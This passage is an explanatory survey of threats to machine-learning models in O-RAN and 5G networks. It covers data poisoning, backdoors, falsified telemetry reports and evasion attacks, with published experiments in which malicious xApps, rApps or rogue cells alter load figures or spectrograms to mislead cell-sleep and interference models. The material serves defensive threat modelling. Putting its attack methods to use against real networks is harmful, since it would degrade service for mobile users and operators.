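# Protecting the inputs of machine learning in wireless networks against poisoning and manipulation

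## What machine-learning mechanisms in a wireless network take in

Wireless networks increasingly use machine learning models to forecast traffic, choose which cell serves a phone, divide up radio capacity and switch equipment off when few people need it. Such a model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it acts on whatever data it receives. Someone who controls a phone, an intruder in a base station, a software supplier or an outside data provider can feed it false data. Protecting the models therefore means protecting their inputs, which include both the data used to train them and the data they read when making live decisions.

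### The network and its controllers

A mobile network has three main parts. User equipment (UE) is any device that connects to the network, such as a phone, a sensor or the modem in a car. Base stations exchange radio signals with nearby UEs and, together with the equipment that runs them, form the radio access network (RAN). The core network authenticates subscribers, tracks their sessions and carries their traffic from the RAN to the internet. A base station typically serves several sectors around its mast and transmits on several carrier frequencies in each. A cell is one carrier frequency in one sector, so several cells often cover the same street.

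Operators traditionally bought a base station as a closed product from one vendor. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body, specifies an architecture called O-RAN that splits the base station into parts from different vendors, with open interfaces between them. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radio unit at the cell site that sends and receives the signal, a distributed unit that schedules transmissions, and a central unit that manages connections and handovers. The distributed and central units can run as software on cloud servers.

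O-RAN also adds two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), platforms on which operators install control applications. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which react within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which work more slowly and draw on data from a wider area. Third parties can write both kinds of application. The E2 interface carries measurements from the distributed and central units to the near-real-time RIC and returns commands to them. The O1 interface carries management data, such as performance counters and alarms, to the management platform that houses the non-real-time RIC. The A1 interface carries policies and supplementary information from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC.

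### Putting a quiet cell to sleep

Energy saving is a simple example of a model at work in this structure. Catalan-Cid, Pueyo and colleagues (2026), in *Demo*, put the RAN's share of a 5G system's energy use at more than 70%. At night, many of the RAN's cells are nearly idle. Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, explain that the operator usually divides cells into coverage cells, which always stay on, and capacity cells, which may sleep. A capacity cell goes to sleep when its load drops below one threshold and wakes when the load on its coverage cell rises above another.

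A model improves on fixed thresholds by looking ahead. With a model in it, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. The base station measures each cell's load, usually as the share of physical resource blocks in use. These blocks are the small units of time and frequency that carry traffic. Phones measure how strongly they receive their own cell and its neighbours, and report the figures to the base station.
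2. The distributed and central units summarise the readings as key performance measurements (KPMs; some papers say KPIs) and send them to the RICs. Engineers call this whole stream of self-reported data telemetry.
3. A model predicts each cell's load over the next period.
4. An rApp compares the prediction with current telemetry and picks the cells that can sleep.
5. The rApp sends its decision to the base station directly over O1, or as a policy over A1 for an xApp to enforce over E2.
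6. Another xApp moves the remaining users to neighbouring cells, and the empty cell switches off.

Catalan-Cid and colleagues describe the middle of this sequence as a design for the BeGREEN research project, not a field trial. The handover step comes from *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), in which a cell sleeps only once it is empty.

Phones' own readings can directly affect the decision to put a cell to sleep. Under a rule in *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025), a small cell with less than half its resource blocks in use may sleep only if every phone on it has a suitable neighbouring cell to move to. That neighbour must also have less than half its resource blocks in use, and its signal must reach the phone at more than −110 dBm, which is weak but usable.

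Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, trained a model for this job on a month of data from a European operator, covering 24 urban sites with 70 5G cells in 15-minute steps. Each row of the training table holds the load of a 5G cell, the loads of the 4G cells in the same sector, the data rate the operator wants to guarantee, and a label: 0 if the 5G cell could have slept, 1 if it had to stay on. The labels come from a separate calculation that simulates moving the 5G traffic onto the 4G cells. The model, a small neural network for time series, reads the last ten steps (two and a half hours) and outputs the probability that the cell must stay on for the next step. The cell sleeps if this probability falls below a threshold, which has to be near 0.2 to guarantee 10 Mbps and keep wrong switch-offs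 under 5%.

The model can switch off a cell that should have stayed on, which Reiss and colleagues call an "outage decision", or keep on a cell that could have slept, which they call a "missed opportunity". Outage decisions harm users, while missed opportunities raise the operator's electricity bill. On a week of data outside the training set, the model delivered 63% to 96% of the savings of a perfect decision-maker, but it exceeded the limit on outage decisions in several cases, partly because two weeks of training data do not contain every pattern of use. *ONDT* (2026), which tested a similar loop in a digital twin (a software replica of a network), saved about 35% of the energy but increased throughput outage by 3 to 4 percentage points. Nobody was tampering with the data in either case, so a defender has to distinguish the effects of false inputs from ordinary mistakes.

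### Four kinds of input

Mayhoub and colleagues sort O-RAN data into eight classes by origin. A coarser division into four is enough for thinking about protection.

The sleep loop acts on reported measurements. The base station counts some of these itself, such as the number of resource blocks it has allocated. Others can be observed only by the phone, such as the signal strength of a neighbouring cell at the phone's location. KPMs combine readings over a time window and often over a whole cell, so an xApp may receive an average without the individual readings.

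Models also take in raw radio signals, which receivers digitise as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the amplitude and phase of the incoming wave. Models use the samples to spot interference, recognise rogue base stations or manage beams. Because the samples are bulky and contain users' data, applications often process them at the base station; some instead send the near-real-time RIC a spectrogram, a picture of signal energy over time and frequency. The sleep loop does not need this kind of input. Unlike with the other inputs, anyone with a transmitter in range can add to the raw signals without access to the network.

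Stored training records include performance counters, alarm logs and configuration histories, which the management platform collects over O1. The month of cell loads that Reiss and colleagues used is one example. In the BeGREEN design, the load predictor can train on an archive from earlier measurement campaigns, or an rApp can collect new telemetry from the live network and retrain the model on it, so reported measurements later become training records.

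The near-real-time RIC receives outside information, called enrichment information, over A1. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the O-RAN specifications explicitly define only one type, the location and velocity of UEs, and let operators and vendors add others. A feed of stadium events, for instance, could indicate to the sleep loop that a quiet cell is about to fill up.

One model's output can also be another's input. Catalan-Cid and colleagues publish the load prediction as a data type that any rApp can subscribe to. This saves work, but it also lets a single false load figure reach applications that never read the original measurement.

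### Models in the core network and on the air interface

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, defines a Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) for machine-learning models in the core network. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) describes two logical parts, one that trains models and one that runs them and supplies the resulting analytics to other core functions. The NWDAF takes in data from those core functions, management data such as alarms and performance measurements, and data from application functions, some of which belong to companies outside the operator. Outside application functions connect through a gateway, the Network Exposure Function.

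3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, *38.300v19.3.0*, lists energy saving, load balancing and mobility among the uses of machine learning in the RAN. These functions need inputs from neighbouring base stations, UEs or both, and a neighbour's input may itself be a prediction. 3GPP specifies how the data moves but not the algorithms that use it, and base stations do not exchange figures on how well their models perform. A base station can therefore receive a neighbour's load forecast in a standard format but has no standard way to learn how accurate it is.

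The same specification covers machine learning on the air interface, the radio link between phone and base station. 3GPP names three features, all part of Release 19 of the standards: beam management (choosing which direction to aim a signal), positioning, and prediction of channel state information (CSI), which describes how the radio path is altering the signal. 3GPP had frozen Release 19 by March 2026, according to Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* (2026), and now allows only corrections to it. The Release 19 framework is for one-sided models, which run entirely on the phone or entirely in the network.

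Release 20 also includes a framework for two-sided models, according to Jain and Chen (2026) in *3GPP Release 20*. Its main use is CSI compression, in which a model on the phone compresses the channel description and a matching model at the base station reconstructs it. They also list prediction of signal measurements by the phone, so a value the network treats as a measurement may be a prediction. In both cases the network depends on the output of a model that it does not run and that another vendor may have built. The detailed protocols are not due to freeze until March 2027, and the final interface definitions until June 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) reported that the 5G items were on schedule in June 2026. For 6G, Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that 3GPP was still studying in October 2026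 whether to build AI into the core's existing functions, give it a separate domain or organise it around agents.

### Poisoning, backdoors, falsified reports and evasion

An attacker can interfere with a model before or after it goes into service. In data poisoning, which happens before, the attacker falsifies training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. In the sleep loop, someone with write access to the archive could relabel busy evenings as times when the cell could have slept, and the model would learn to switch cells off when people need them.

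A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The load predictor might wrongly forecast an empty cell when the number of connected phones follows a particular sequence, but work normally otherwise. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an xApp that shares out network capacity fairly until a trigger makes it disadvantage certain users. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

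A falsified report is a false measurement that reaches a model already in operation. Suppose a compromised distributed unit reports that a full coverage cell is nearly idle. The capacity cell beside it then stays asleep, and users' connections slow down. The sleeping cell's data cannot correct the error because, as Bouton and colleagues note, its utilisation reads zero while it sleeps and the wake-up rule uses only data from the coverage cell.

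Evasion means altering a live input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Small alterations can be enough. Ten load readings, each slightly too low, might together push the model of Reiss and colleagues across its threshold, even though none looks odd alone. Falsifying a report can be a means of evasion, but the two terms differ. Evasion exploits the way a particular model responds, whereas a crudely falsified load report misleads a fixed threshold as easily as a neural network. Evasion can also involve altering radio signals, which are not reports.

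Papers use the word "poisoning" loosely. Groen and colleagues illustrate data poisoning with a phone that reports low throughput while enjoying high throughput, which is poisoning if an xApp or rApp later trains on the report. Some O-RAN papers also use the word when the same false report misleads an xApp that is already running. Readers need to know which meaning a paper intends, because the defences differ. Cleaning stored training data does not stop a running xApp from acting on a false report, and checking new reports does not repair a model that has already learned from bad records. Where a loop retrains on its own telemetry, one false report can both mislead the current decision and corrupt later training.

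### Authentic data and true data

Groen and colleagues also describe an attacker who sits on the connection between a base station and the near-real-time RIC and injects false reports there. Encryption and authentication on the interface defend against this attack by letting the RIC verify that a message came from the component it names and that nobody changed it on the way. These checks establish that the data is authentic, but not that it matches the actual state of the network.

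The sleep rule with the −110 dBm limit illustrates the gap. The rule keeps a cell on unless every phone has a usable neighbouring cell. Someone who controls a single phone in the cell could make it report that it receives no neighbouring cell. The phone has a valid subscription, so the core network authenticates it. The base station receives the report unaltered, and E2 delivers it intact. Every cryptographic check succeeds, but the cell stays on all night unnecessarily.

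Information from outside the network has the same weakness. Sarikaya and Schott explain that TLS 1.3, which also secures web traffic, protects the link between an outside application function and the core's gateway against tampering and replay. This protection does not stop a properly authenticated supplier from sending a wrong forecast.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. Mayhoub and colleagues point out that O-RAN reports some throughput and volume figures in kilobits where the 3GPP originals use megabits. If a base station's software still uses the old unit, the figure will be wrong by a factor of a thousand even though the report is authentic.

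Checking whether a reported value is true requires evidence from outside the message that carries it. Cell load can often be checked this way, because the base station's count of resource blocks should roughly agree with the traffic measured in the core network. But a phone may be the only source of data on a neighbouring cell's signal strength at its position.

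## Listing the inputs and who could falsify them

An operator has to know what its inputs are and who can change them before it can check them. For example, the load figure used to decide whether a cell sleeps starts as a count inside a base station. It then crosses an interface, is stored in a database and may end up in a training archive. Different companies may have built each of these parts.

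### Tracing an input from origin to decision

Security engineers call this work threat modelling. For a machine-learning loop, it comes down to four steps:

1. Follow each input from the device that first measures it to the decision that uses it, including every store, average and conversion in between.
2. At each point, write down who can change the value, starting with whoever controls the device that produces it.
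3. For each of those people or companies, state what they know about the model and what they stand to gain.
4. Rank the results by how much harm a false value would do and how likely someone is to manage it.

The trace has to cover more than measurements. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes an attacker who alters an application's request for data, rather than the data itself, so that the application receives the wrong data set. It also describes an attacker who changes the clocks of the cloud servers that run the RAN software. A load predictor could then receive correct figures with the wrong timestamps.

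Where the operator retrains the model on live telemetry, the trace also has to follow each report into the training archive.

To rank threats, the O-RAN ALLIANCE rates the severity and likelihood of each as low, medium or high. A high-severity threat is a high risk unless its likelihood is low, which makes it a medium risk. Scoring each use of a model separately makes sense, because a false signal reading that only wastes electricity in the sleep loop could cause dropped calls in a handover model. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025) provides a method and a software tool for rating attacks on one specific use of machine learning in O-RAN. Kumar's master's thesis with the equipment maker Nokia, *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (2024), applies threat modelling to machine learning in the RAN.

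### Six positions an attacker can hold

The cheapest attack is to send false reports from a UE. Anyone can buy a phone and a subscription, although falsifying the modem's reports takes modified firmware or a software-defined radio. The attacker controls only what that phone reports and knows little about the model, but can observe whether nearby cells are transmitting. One phone is enough to keep a cell awake if the sleep rule requires a usable neighbouring cell for every phone. Putting a busy cell to sleep this way is much harder, because the base station itself counts the resource blocks in use.

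A jammer can get a similar effect from honest phones. If it drowns out a neighbouring cell's signals, every phone nearby truthfully reports that it cannot detect that cell. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's catalogue lists jamming of the signals that phones use to find and measure cells as a threat, and rates both its severity and likelihood as high.

A cell can report false values for its own load and for its phones' readings, which all pass through it, if an intruder has compromised it or its owner has configured it to do so. Where operators earn more by serving more users, each has a financial reason to keep the users it has. In the sleep loop, a selfish owner would overstate the cell's load so that the controller leaves it on, while a saboteur would understate the load to get the cell switched off.

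An attacker on the E2 path can change the reports of every cell behind that link. Encryption and authentication stop this attacker unless they obtain the keys. Tracing the input may also show that the attacker cannot affect the decision. For example, an rApp that reads cell load only over O1 is unaffected by tampering on E2. The experiments in *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* covered E2, A1 and F1 (the link between the central and distributed units) in an open-source O-RAN deployment. The attacks were meant to deny service and degrade performance, so they provide little evidence of how easily an attacker on E2 could insert a believable false load figure.

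A malicious xApp runs inside the controller, the near-real-time RIC, which keeps a database of reports from base stations and data from xApps. If the xApp has write access, it can replace a value in the database after E2 has delivered it intact and before another xApp reads it. It can read much of the same data as its victim and may also have access to the resulting decisions, so the attacker can learn how the victim's model responds without a copy of it. The xApp may come from a dishonest vendor, or from an honest one whose code somebody has tampered with.

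rApps on the slower RIC raise the same problem, and Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, analyses the threats from those that third parties write. At the end of 2024 the O-RAN ALLIANCE noted that it had not yet specified security measures for installing rApps or a framework for testing them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) lists new requirements to verify the authenticity and integrity of software before installation and to control rApps' access to data. Verifying the software shows who supplied it and that nobody has altered it since, but an authentic application can still misuse its write access.

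An insider works for the operator or a contractor and has legitimate access to the training archive, the labels or the model. Insiders may know everything about the model, including its threshold and the date of its next retraining.

An outside supplier provides event calendars, location data or ready-made training sets. It usually knows what data the operator asked for but little about the model that uses it. Even an honest supplier may have an intruder in its systems, and the operator has no direct way to find out.

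### Ranking the inputs of the sleep loop

The table applies the four steps to an operator that encrypts E2, runs third-party xApps and retrains its model on live telemetry. The scores are judgements about that network and would differ for other networks.

| Input and its path | Who could falsify it | What they need to know | What they may want | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
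| Neighbouring cell's signal: phone → base station → RIC | Dishonest UE | That one phone without a neighbour keeps the cell on | Better service, or a higher electricity bill for the operator | Low | High | Medium |
| Cell load: base station → E2 or O1 → RIC | Compromised or selfish cell | Roughly where the sleep threshold lies | To keep its users, or to leave them short of capacity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
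| Reports from many cells, in transit on E2 | Someone on the E2 path | The message format and the keys | To disrupt service across a district | High | Low | Medium |
| Stored reports: RIC database → other xApps | Malicious xApp | Which fields the other xApps read | To make a rival's xApp fail, or to disrupt service | High | Medium | High |
| Load history and labels: archive → training | Insider | How the operator labels the data and when it retrains | Revenge, or a bribe | High | Medium | High |
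| Event calendar: supplier → A1 → RIC | Outside supplier, or an intruder in its systems | The data format | To disrupt service on a busy day | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Throughput after each sleep decision: phones and cells → archive → retraining | Dishonest UEs or cells | That the operator retrains on this figure | To make the model switch off too many cells or too few | High | Medium | High |

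The dishonest UE and the attacker on E2 are both rated medium risk. Sending false data from one phone is easy but affects only one cell, while tampering on E2 could affect a whole district but requires the keys. Without encryption on E2, the likelihood of that attack would rise to at least medium and its risk to high. The UE's risk would also rise if one person controlled phones in hundreds of cells.

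All three high-risk rows involve stored data. A false value in a database can cause errors in every application that reads it, and one in a training archive can affect each new version of the model until somebody finds it. This operator should therefore check who can write to its databases before it examines individual phones.

### O-RAN's threat catalogue

The O-RAN ALLIANCE gives each threat in its catalogue a code. T-AIML-DP-01 to 03 cover data poisoning and differ in how much the attacker knows:

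- In DP-01, the black-box case, the attacker controls a data source and knows only what goes into the model and what comes out. In the sleep loop, this could be someone who has compromised a base station and can see when cells switch off.
- In DP-02, the grey-box case, the attacker can also query the training database, the live data stream or the model, and can use the answers to work out which false records would do the most damage.
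- In DP-03, the white-box case, the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings, such as thresholds. This makes it possible to poison the data slowly, which the ALLIANCE considers very challenging to detect.

T-AIML-MS-02 concerns manipulated feedback. A deployed model can use data about its results to improve, and an attacker can falsify that data. In the sleep loop, the feedback could be the throughput that users get after a cell switches off. If someone inflates that figure, the model learns to switch off more cells than it should. Checking the original training set would not reveal the problem, because the attacker changed only the feedback.

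T-AIML-EV-01 covers evasion by an attacker who tampers with a model's input inside one of the RICs. The threat is grey-box, meaning the attacker knows something about the model, such as its gradient, which describes how the output shifts when an input changes slightly. The entry fits a malicious xApp well, but it is a poor fit for a phone that sends false readings, because those readings are already false before they reach the network.

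Other entries cover the management platform that houses the non-real-time RIC, which O-RAN calls service management and orchestration (SMO). In T-SMO-11, an insider uses authorised access to poison the training data or models stored there. In T-SMO-31, an outsider corrupts machine-learning data held by an external source, and the platform then uses it. T-SMO-32 is the same attack on enrichment information, such as the event calendar. Both attacks exploit the operator's lack of control over the source's security.

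The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. Version 5.00, which the ALLIANCE completed in December 2024, rates every AI/ML threat as high in severity, so the overall risk depends on likelihood alone. The likelihood rating depends mostly on how much skill the attack takes. But DP-01, DP-02 and DP-03 all have medium likelihood, though the white-box attacker needs far more knowledge than the black-box one.

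Some attacks also appear twice with different ratings. T-AIML-IM-1, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, is much the same as DP-01, but the ALLIANCE rates the first a medium risk and the second a high one. It rates altering live inputs a medium risk under T-AIML-IM-2 and a high one under EV-01.

The ALLIANCE has since revised the catalogue. Version 8.00, from February 2026, added new evasion threats and stated the vulnerabilities behind the existing AI/ML threats, which version 5.00 had left out of its entries for data poisoning, feedback and evasion. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), version 9.00 changed which assets some AI threats apply to and added residual risk, the risk that remains after taking the applicable security requirements into account. The E2 row of the table shows why this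 matters, since encryption lowers the risk there from high to medium. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* (2026) announced another 66 new or updated documents in October, so it is worth checking for a later version of the catalogue.

The security requirements have also changed. In version 5.00, the O-RAN ALLIANCE acknowledged that it had not yet specified security for training data, trained models or their predictions. By February 2026, it reported that its requirements included continuous security monitoring of AI/ML and checks on the components a model depends on.

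### Why 3GPP set no requirement

The November 2022 draft of 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)*, a technical report with the number TR 33.877, covers machine learning for energy saving, load balancing and handovers. Its two key issues are user privacy and data poisoning. Phones and base stations supply the training data, so an attacker who controls some of them could influence energy use, load and handovers, and might cause outages. However, the draft has only "N/A" under "potential security requirements", with a note that leaves countermeasures to the implementation, which in practice means to each vendor.

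Nearly all of this text came from *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022), a proposal that the equipment maker Ericsson had submitted a month earlier. The argument is that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, and vendors may use different algorithms for the same task. According to Ericsson (2023), one of the principles 3GPP had agreed for its work on machine learning in the RAN was to leave algorithms and models to the implementation.

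There is a good case for this choice. A method of cleaning training data that works for a neural network may be useless for a simple regression, and a standard that prescribed one method could lock vendors into a defence that attackers soon learn to avoid. As a vendor, Ericsson also benefits from being free to choose its own methods, but that does not make the technical argument wrong.

The argument for leaving everything to vendors is weaker for the inputs. 3GPP standardises those, so it could require checks on them without knowing anything about the model. The O-RAN ALLIANCE already has a similar requirement that the near-real-time RIC validate what it receives over E2, whichever xApps it hosts. Relying on vendors alone also causes problems when equipment from different vendors has to work together, as when base stations exchange load forecasts.

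The draft also assumes a fairly weak attacker. Ericsson's proposal described a black-box attacker who did not know which uses of machine learning the network supported and might have no way to judge whether an attack was working. By November, 3GPP had changed "black box" to "grey box" and accepted that the attacker might have some knowledge of the use case, although the next sentence still said the attacker had none. With cell sleep, such an attacker can easily check whether the attack is working, because anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can tell whether a cell has stopped transmitting. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's description of DP-01, an attacker can poison a model knowing only its inputs and outputs.

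3GPP approved TR 33.877 and placed it under change control in June 2023. It has since worked on AI security again in another report, TR 33.785, and in its work on 6G. A proposal to 3GPP's security group would give AI its own area in the 6G security study, covering both AI that runs the network and network services for AI. *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) was an early draft in February 2026, and a 2026 3GPP draft of the AI part contained only placeholders for the key issues. It is therefore unclear from these drafts whether 6G will have a requirement on poisoning.

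### How realistic the assumed attackers are

Experiments on these attacks usually start with the attacker already in position, so their results matter to an operator only if someone could get into that position in its own network.

An attacker probably doesn't need to know much about the model. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2026) presents an evasion attack that works without access to the model's internals and runs within O-RAN's time limits. The paper tests the attack on a commercial emulator, Keysight's RICtest, and on an Open RAN testbed, and finds that common AI-based defences give only partial protection. A live network is larger and changes less predictably than a testbed, which could make the attack harder, but it also gives the attacker more time to observe.

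The selfish cell is plausible only in some networks. Where one operator owns both the cells and the controller, false data sent for profit would deceive the cell's own owner. The threat is more plausible where operators share equipment, and O-RAN's catalogue has a separate group of threats for shared radio units. A cell could be compromised in any network, and base stations often stand on roofs and beside roads. The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns that an intruder at a site could get in through unsecured management ports, and it rates physical intrusion as high in severity and medium in likelihood.

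Attacks on E2 are easiest to demonstrate in a laboratory. An unmodified open-source deployment, like the one in *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, shows what happens under the default settings. A commercial operator may have protected the link, in which case the attacker would first have to steal keys or take over the equipment at one end.

A malicious xApp is a more realistic threat when operators install more third-party applications and allow them more write access. This risk is likely to grow, since the O-RAN ALLIANCE reported in April 2026 that AI-driven control was moving from experiments to industrial-scale deployment.

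Insiders and outside suppliers need the least technical skill. Someone with permission to edit the training archive can relabel records with an ordinary database tool, and a supplier only has to send a wrong forecast.

There appears to be no public record of anyone falsifying the inputs of a machine-learning model in a commercial mobile network. The O-RAN ALLIANCE cites no incident in the AI/ML entries of version 5.00. The *Open RAN Security Report*, from the Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), lists AI/ML poisoning as an open challenge.

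The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that the threat is small. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* notes that such attacks are hard to detect because models keep changing as they train on new data. An operator could also mistake the effects of a false report for an ordinary model error.

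## Estimating the damage from false live reports

The severity ratings above for the sleep loop's inputs were judgements. An operator can replace some of them with measurements by running the same period of network activity twice, once with true reports and once with falsified ones, and comparing the effects on users. Traffic and phone movements have to be the same in both runs, so these tests usually take place in a laboratory, a simulator or an emulator (software that responds to the controller as real network equipment would).

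### What to compare

A false report harms users through a chain of effects, and a test can measure each link:

1. The model's output: how often it changes, and whether it changes to what the attacker wants.
2. The network's decision: which cells switch off, or which phones move to another cell.
3. The service users get: throughput, errors, delays and lost connections.
4. Recovery: how long service takes to return to normal once the false reports stop.

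Many studies focus on model accuracy, the share of correct outputs, which belongs to the first link. Accuracy counts every mistake equally. A sleep model that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If false reports make it switch a cell off in the four busiest quarter-hours, its accuracy for the day drops by only about four percentage points, although hundreds of people may have had poor service. Four mistakes at 3 a.m. would lower accuracy just as much, though perhaps nobody would notice them.

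The comparison also needs a baseline with no attacker, because the energy-saving loop in *ONDT* caused some extra outage even then. Only outage beyond that baseline would count as attack damage. A test should also record how long the damage lasts, since the loop can reverse its own decisions. It switches a cell off when the model predicts low load, but switches it back on when users' measured throughput breaks the outage limit. A false load report could therefore switch off a busy cell, and true throughput reports would then switch it back on. An attacker who could falsify both kinds of report would keep the cell off for longer.

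Averages can hide which users are harmed. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates a cell that divides its capacity among three slices, which are virtual networks with separate service guarantees. One slice carries mobile broadband, one carries traffic that needs very low delay, and one serves large numbers of simple devices such as sensors. A slice meets its guarantee if, over the last 20 time slots, its average data rate is above a minimum and the base station has served a large enough share of its requests (95% for the low-delay slice).

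The attacker in this simulation could jam at most five of the cell's 11 resource blocks at a time. Broadband needed five blocks, while the other two slices needed four between them, so the attacker's own learning algorithm concentrated on those two. Both often missed their guarantees, while broadband was barely affected and recovered fastest when the jamming stopped. A test of false reports can also measure how often each slice misses its guarantees and how quickly it recovers, although this attack did not falsify any reports.

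### The 2024 interference classifier

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that traced effects from the model to users' service. The researchers built a small LTE/5G network in a laboratory, with software-defined radios as the base station, the phone and a jammer. The only earlier work they knew of on attacking xApps had simulated the network in MATLAB.

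The xApp checked whether a jammer was interfering with the phone's signal. If it detected one, the base station adapted its coding to the conditions, which slows the connection but keeps errors down. Otherwise, the base station used the fastest setting it could. One version of the xApp took spectrograms as input, and the other took four KPMs: signal quality, data rate, coding setting and block error rate (the share of data blocks that arrive damaged).

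The attacker was a malicious xApp on the same near-real-time RIC, with complete information about the classifier's model and the ability to change entries in the shared database. It altered the data slightly before the classifier read it, so that the classifier would label a jammed signal as clean. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on KPMs. Chiejina and colleagues describe this as degradation of up to 100% and 96.3%; in percentage points, the falls are 98 and 94.2.

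In a test of the effect on service, the phone sent data for three minutes and the jammer was turned on halfway through. With the classifier deceived, the base station did not adapt, so throughput fell and block errors rose. The false data caused this harm only because there was real interference to hide. An attacker would therefore need a jammer as well as a malicious xApp, or have to wait for interference from another source.

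Chiejina and colleagues then defended the classifier with distillation. They trained one model with a setting that evens out its output probabilities, then used those probabilities and the correct labels to train a second model of the same design. The second model should be less sensitive to small changes in its input. Under attack, it was 96% accurate on spectrograms and 98.3% on KPMs, and throughput was about the same as without an attack. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data, helped less. The experiment covered only two methods of altering the data and used a strong jammer, so it does not show how well the defence works against other attacks or weaker interference.

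### Attacking a model without knowing how it works

In 2025, Gajjar and colleagues dropped the assumption that an attacker has a complete copy of the operator's model, which may be unrealistic. Their malicious xApp observes the interference classifier's inputs and outputs and trains a substitute model on them. It still needs write access to the shared data, which it could get if the operator gives applications more permissions than they need.

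The near-real-time RIC's speed was a weak defence. Computing a new alteration for each spectrogram took 1.4 to 4 seconds with two of the substitute models, so 64.5% to 87.5% of spectrograms reached the classifier unaltered. But Gajjar and colleagues avoided the delay by preparing a single alteration in advance and applying it to every spectrogram.

The prepared alteration had to be larger, however. When changes to the input were limited to 0.1, the classifier was still 98.8% accurate, whereas accuracy had fallen to 0% at that limit in the 2024 experiment. At a limit of 0.5, accuracy fell to 37.3%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and attack methods. When Gajjar and colleagues ran the attack over the air, the xApp could not reliably detect the jammer, throughput fell and block errors rose, as in 2024.

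They also attacked a power-saving rApp that does much the same job as the sleep loop. It reads the recent load of a coverage cell, its two capacity cells and their neighbours, then chooses one of six commands to switch one or both capacity cells on or off. The attacker was a malicious rApp that could change the stored load figures. On 40 days of data from a real city network, the largest alteration changed about 90% of the power-saving rApp's decisions, and 69% of attempts produced the exact command the attacker wanted. At the smallest alteration, these figures were 7% and 1%.

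Gajjar and colleagues then tested the effect on service in a commercial emulator, modelling three coverage cells and six capacity cells with a number of users that rose and fell over time. At peak load, the attacker caused two capacity cells to be switched off. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly. The paper plots the drop without giving a percentage and does not count lost connections. The test shows that altered load figures can harm users at a busy time, but it gives little basis for predicting the size of the harm in a city.

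Distillation did much worse than it had in 2024. The attacker had to increase the average size of the alteration by only 0.05 to defeat it on the spectrogram classifier, compared with 0.16 for adversarial training. The ranking of the two defences had reversed, probably because Gajjar and colleagues trained on examples with seven different sizes of alteration, while Chiejina and colleagues had used one. The newer result may still overstate how well adversarial training works, because in the power-saving test the defender generated the training examples with the same substitute model that the attacker used. A real operator would not know which model to choose.

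### A cell that misreports its own figures

Someone who controls a cell can put false figures into the shared database through the cell's normal reports, without needing write access. *Rogue Cell* (2025) tests this kind of attack in a network where different operators run different cells under a shared controller. The attack, called APATE, targets traffic steering, in which an xApp decides which cell should serve each phone. A malicious cell alters the KPMs it reports about itself, causing the xApp to assign it more phones than it should.

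The testbed connected a simulated radio network of six cells and 50 UEs to real controller software from the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project. The xApp's decisions changed the simulated network, which then produced the next set of reports. This closed loop is more realistic than altering a fixed table of data, because a false report can affect what every other cell measures afterwards.

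An attacker who runs a cell knows its true figures and can count the phones it receives, so they can easily tell whether a false report has worked. They could also study the controller's code in advance, because it is public. A proprietary xApp would make that preparation harder, but the operator could not hide the number of phones it sends to the cell.

On average, the malicious cell served 10.61 UEs, compared with 4.27 when its reports were true. This is an increase of 148.5%, not the 248.5% that *Rogue Cell* reports, because 10.61 is 2.485 times 4.27. If all 50 UEs stayed connected, the other five cells together lost about six, or 14% of the UEs they would otherwise have served. That is a serious loss if operators earn money for each user they serve.

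The experiment counted phones but did not measure the service they received. If the malicious cell had spare capacity, its new users might not have noticed any difference. But with honest reports, the cell's share was only 4.27 phones, about half the average of 8.3 per cell, so there may have been a good reason for the xApp to send it few. *Rogue Cell* also proposes a detector, MARRS, which compares reports across the network.

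### False reports on the way to the controller

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sits on the E2 path or has compromised a central or distributed unit. Despite the paper's title, the attacker falsifies live reports and does not alter the training data. The attacker needs no access to the RIC's database.

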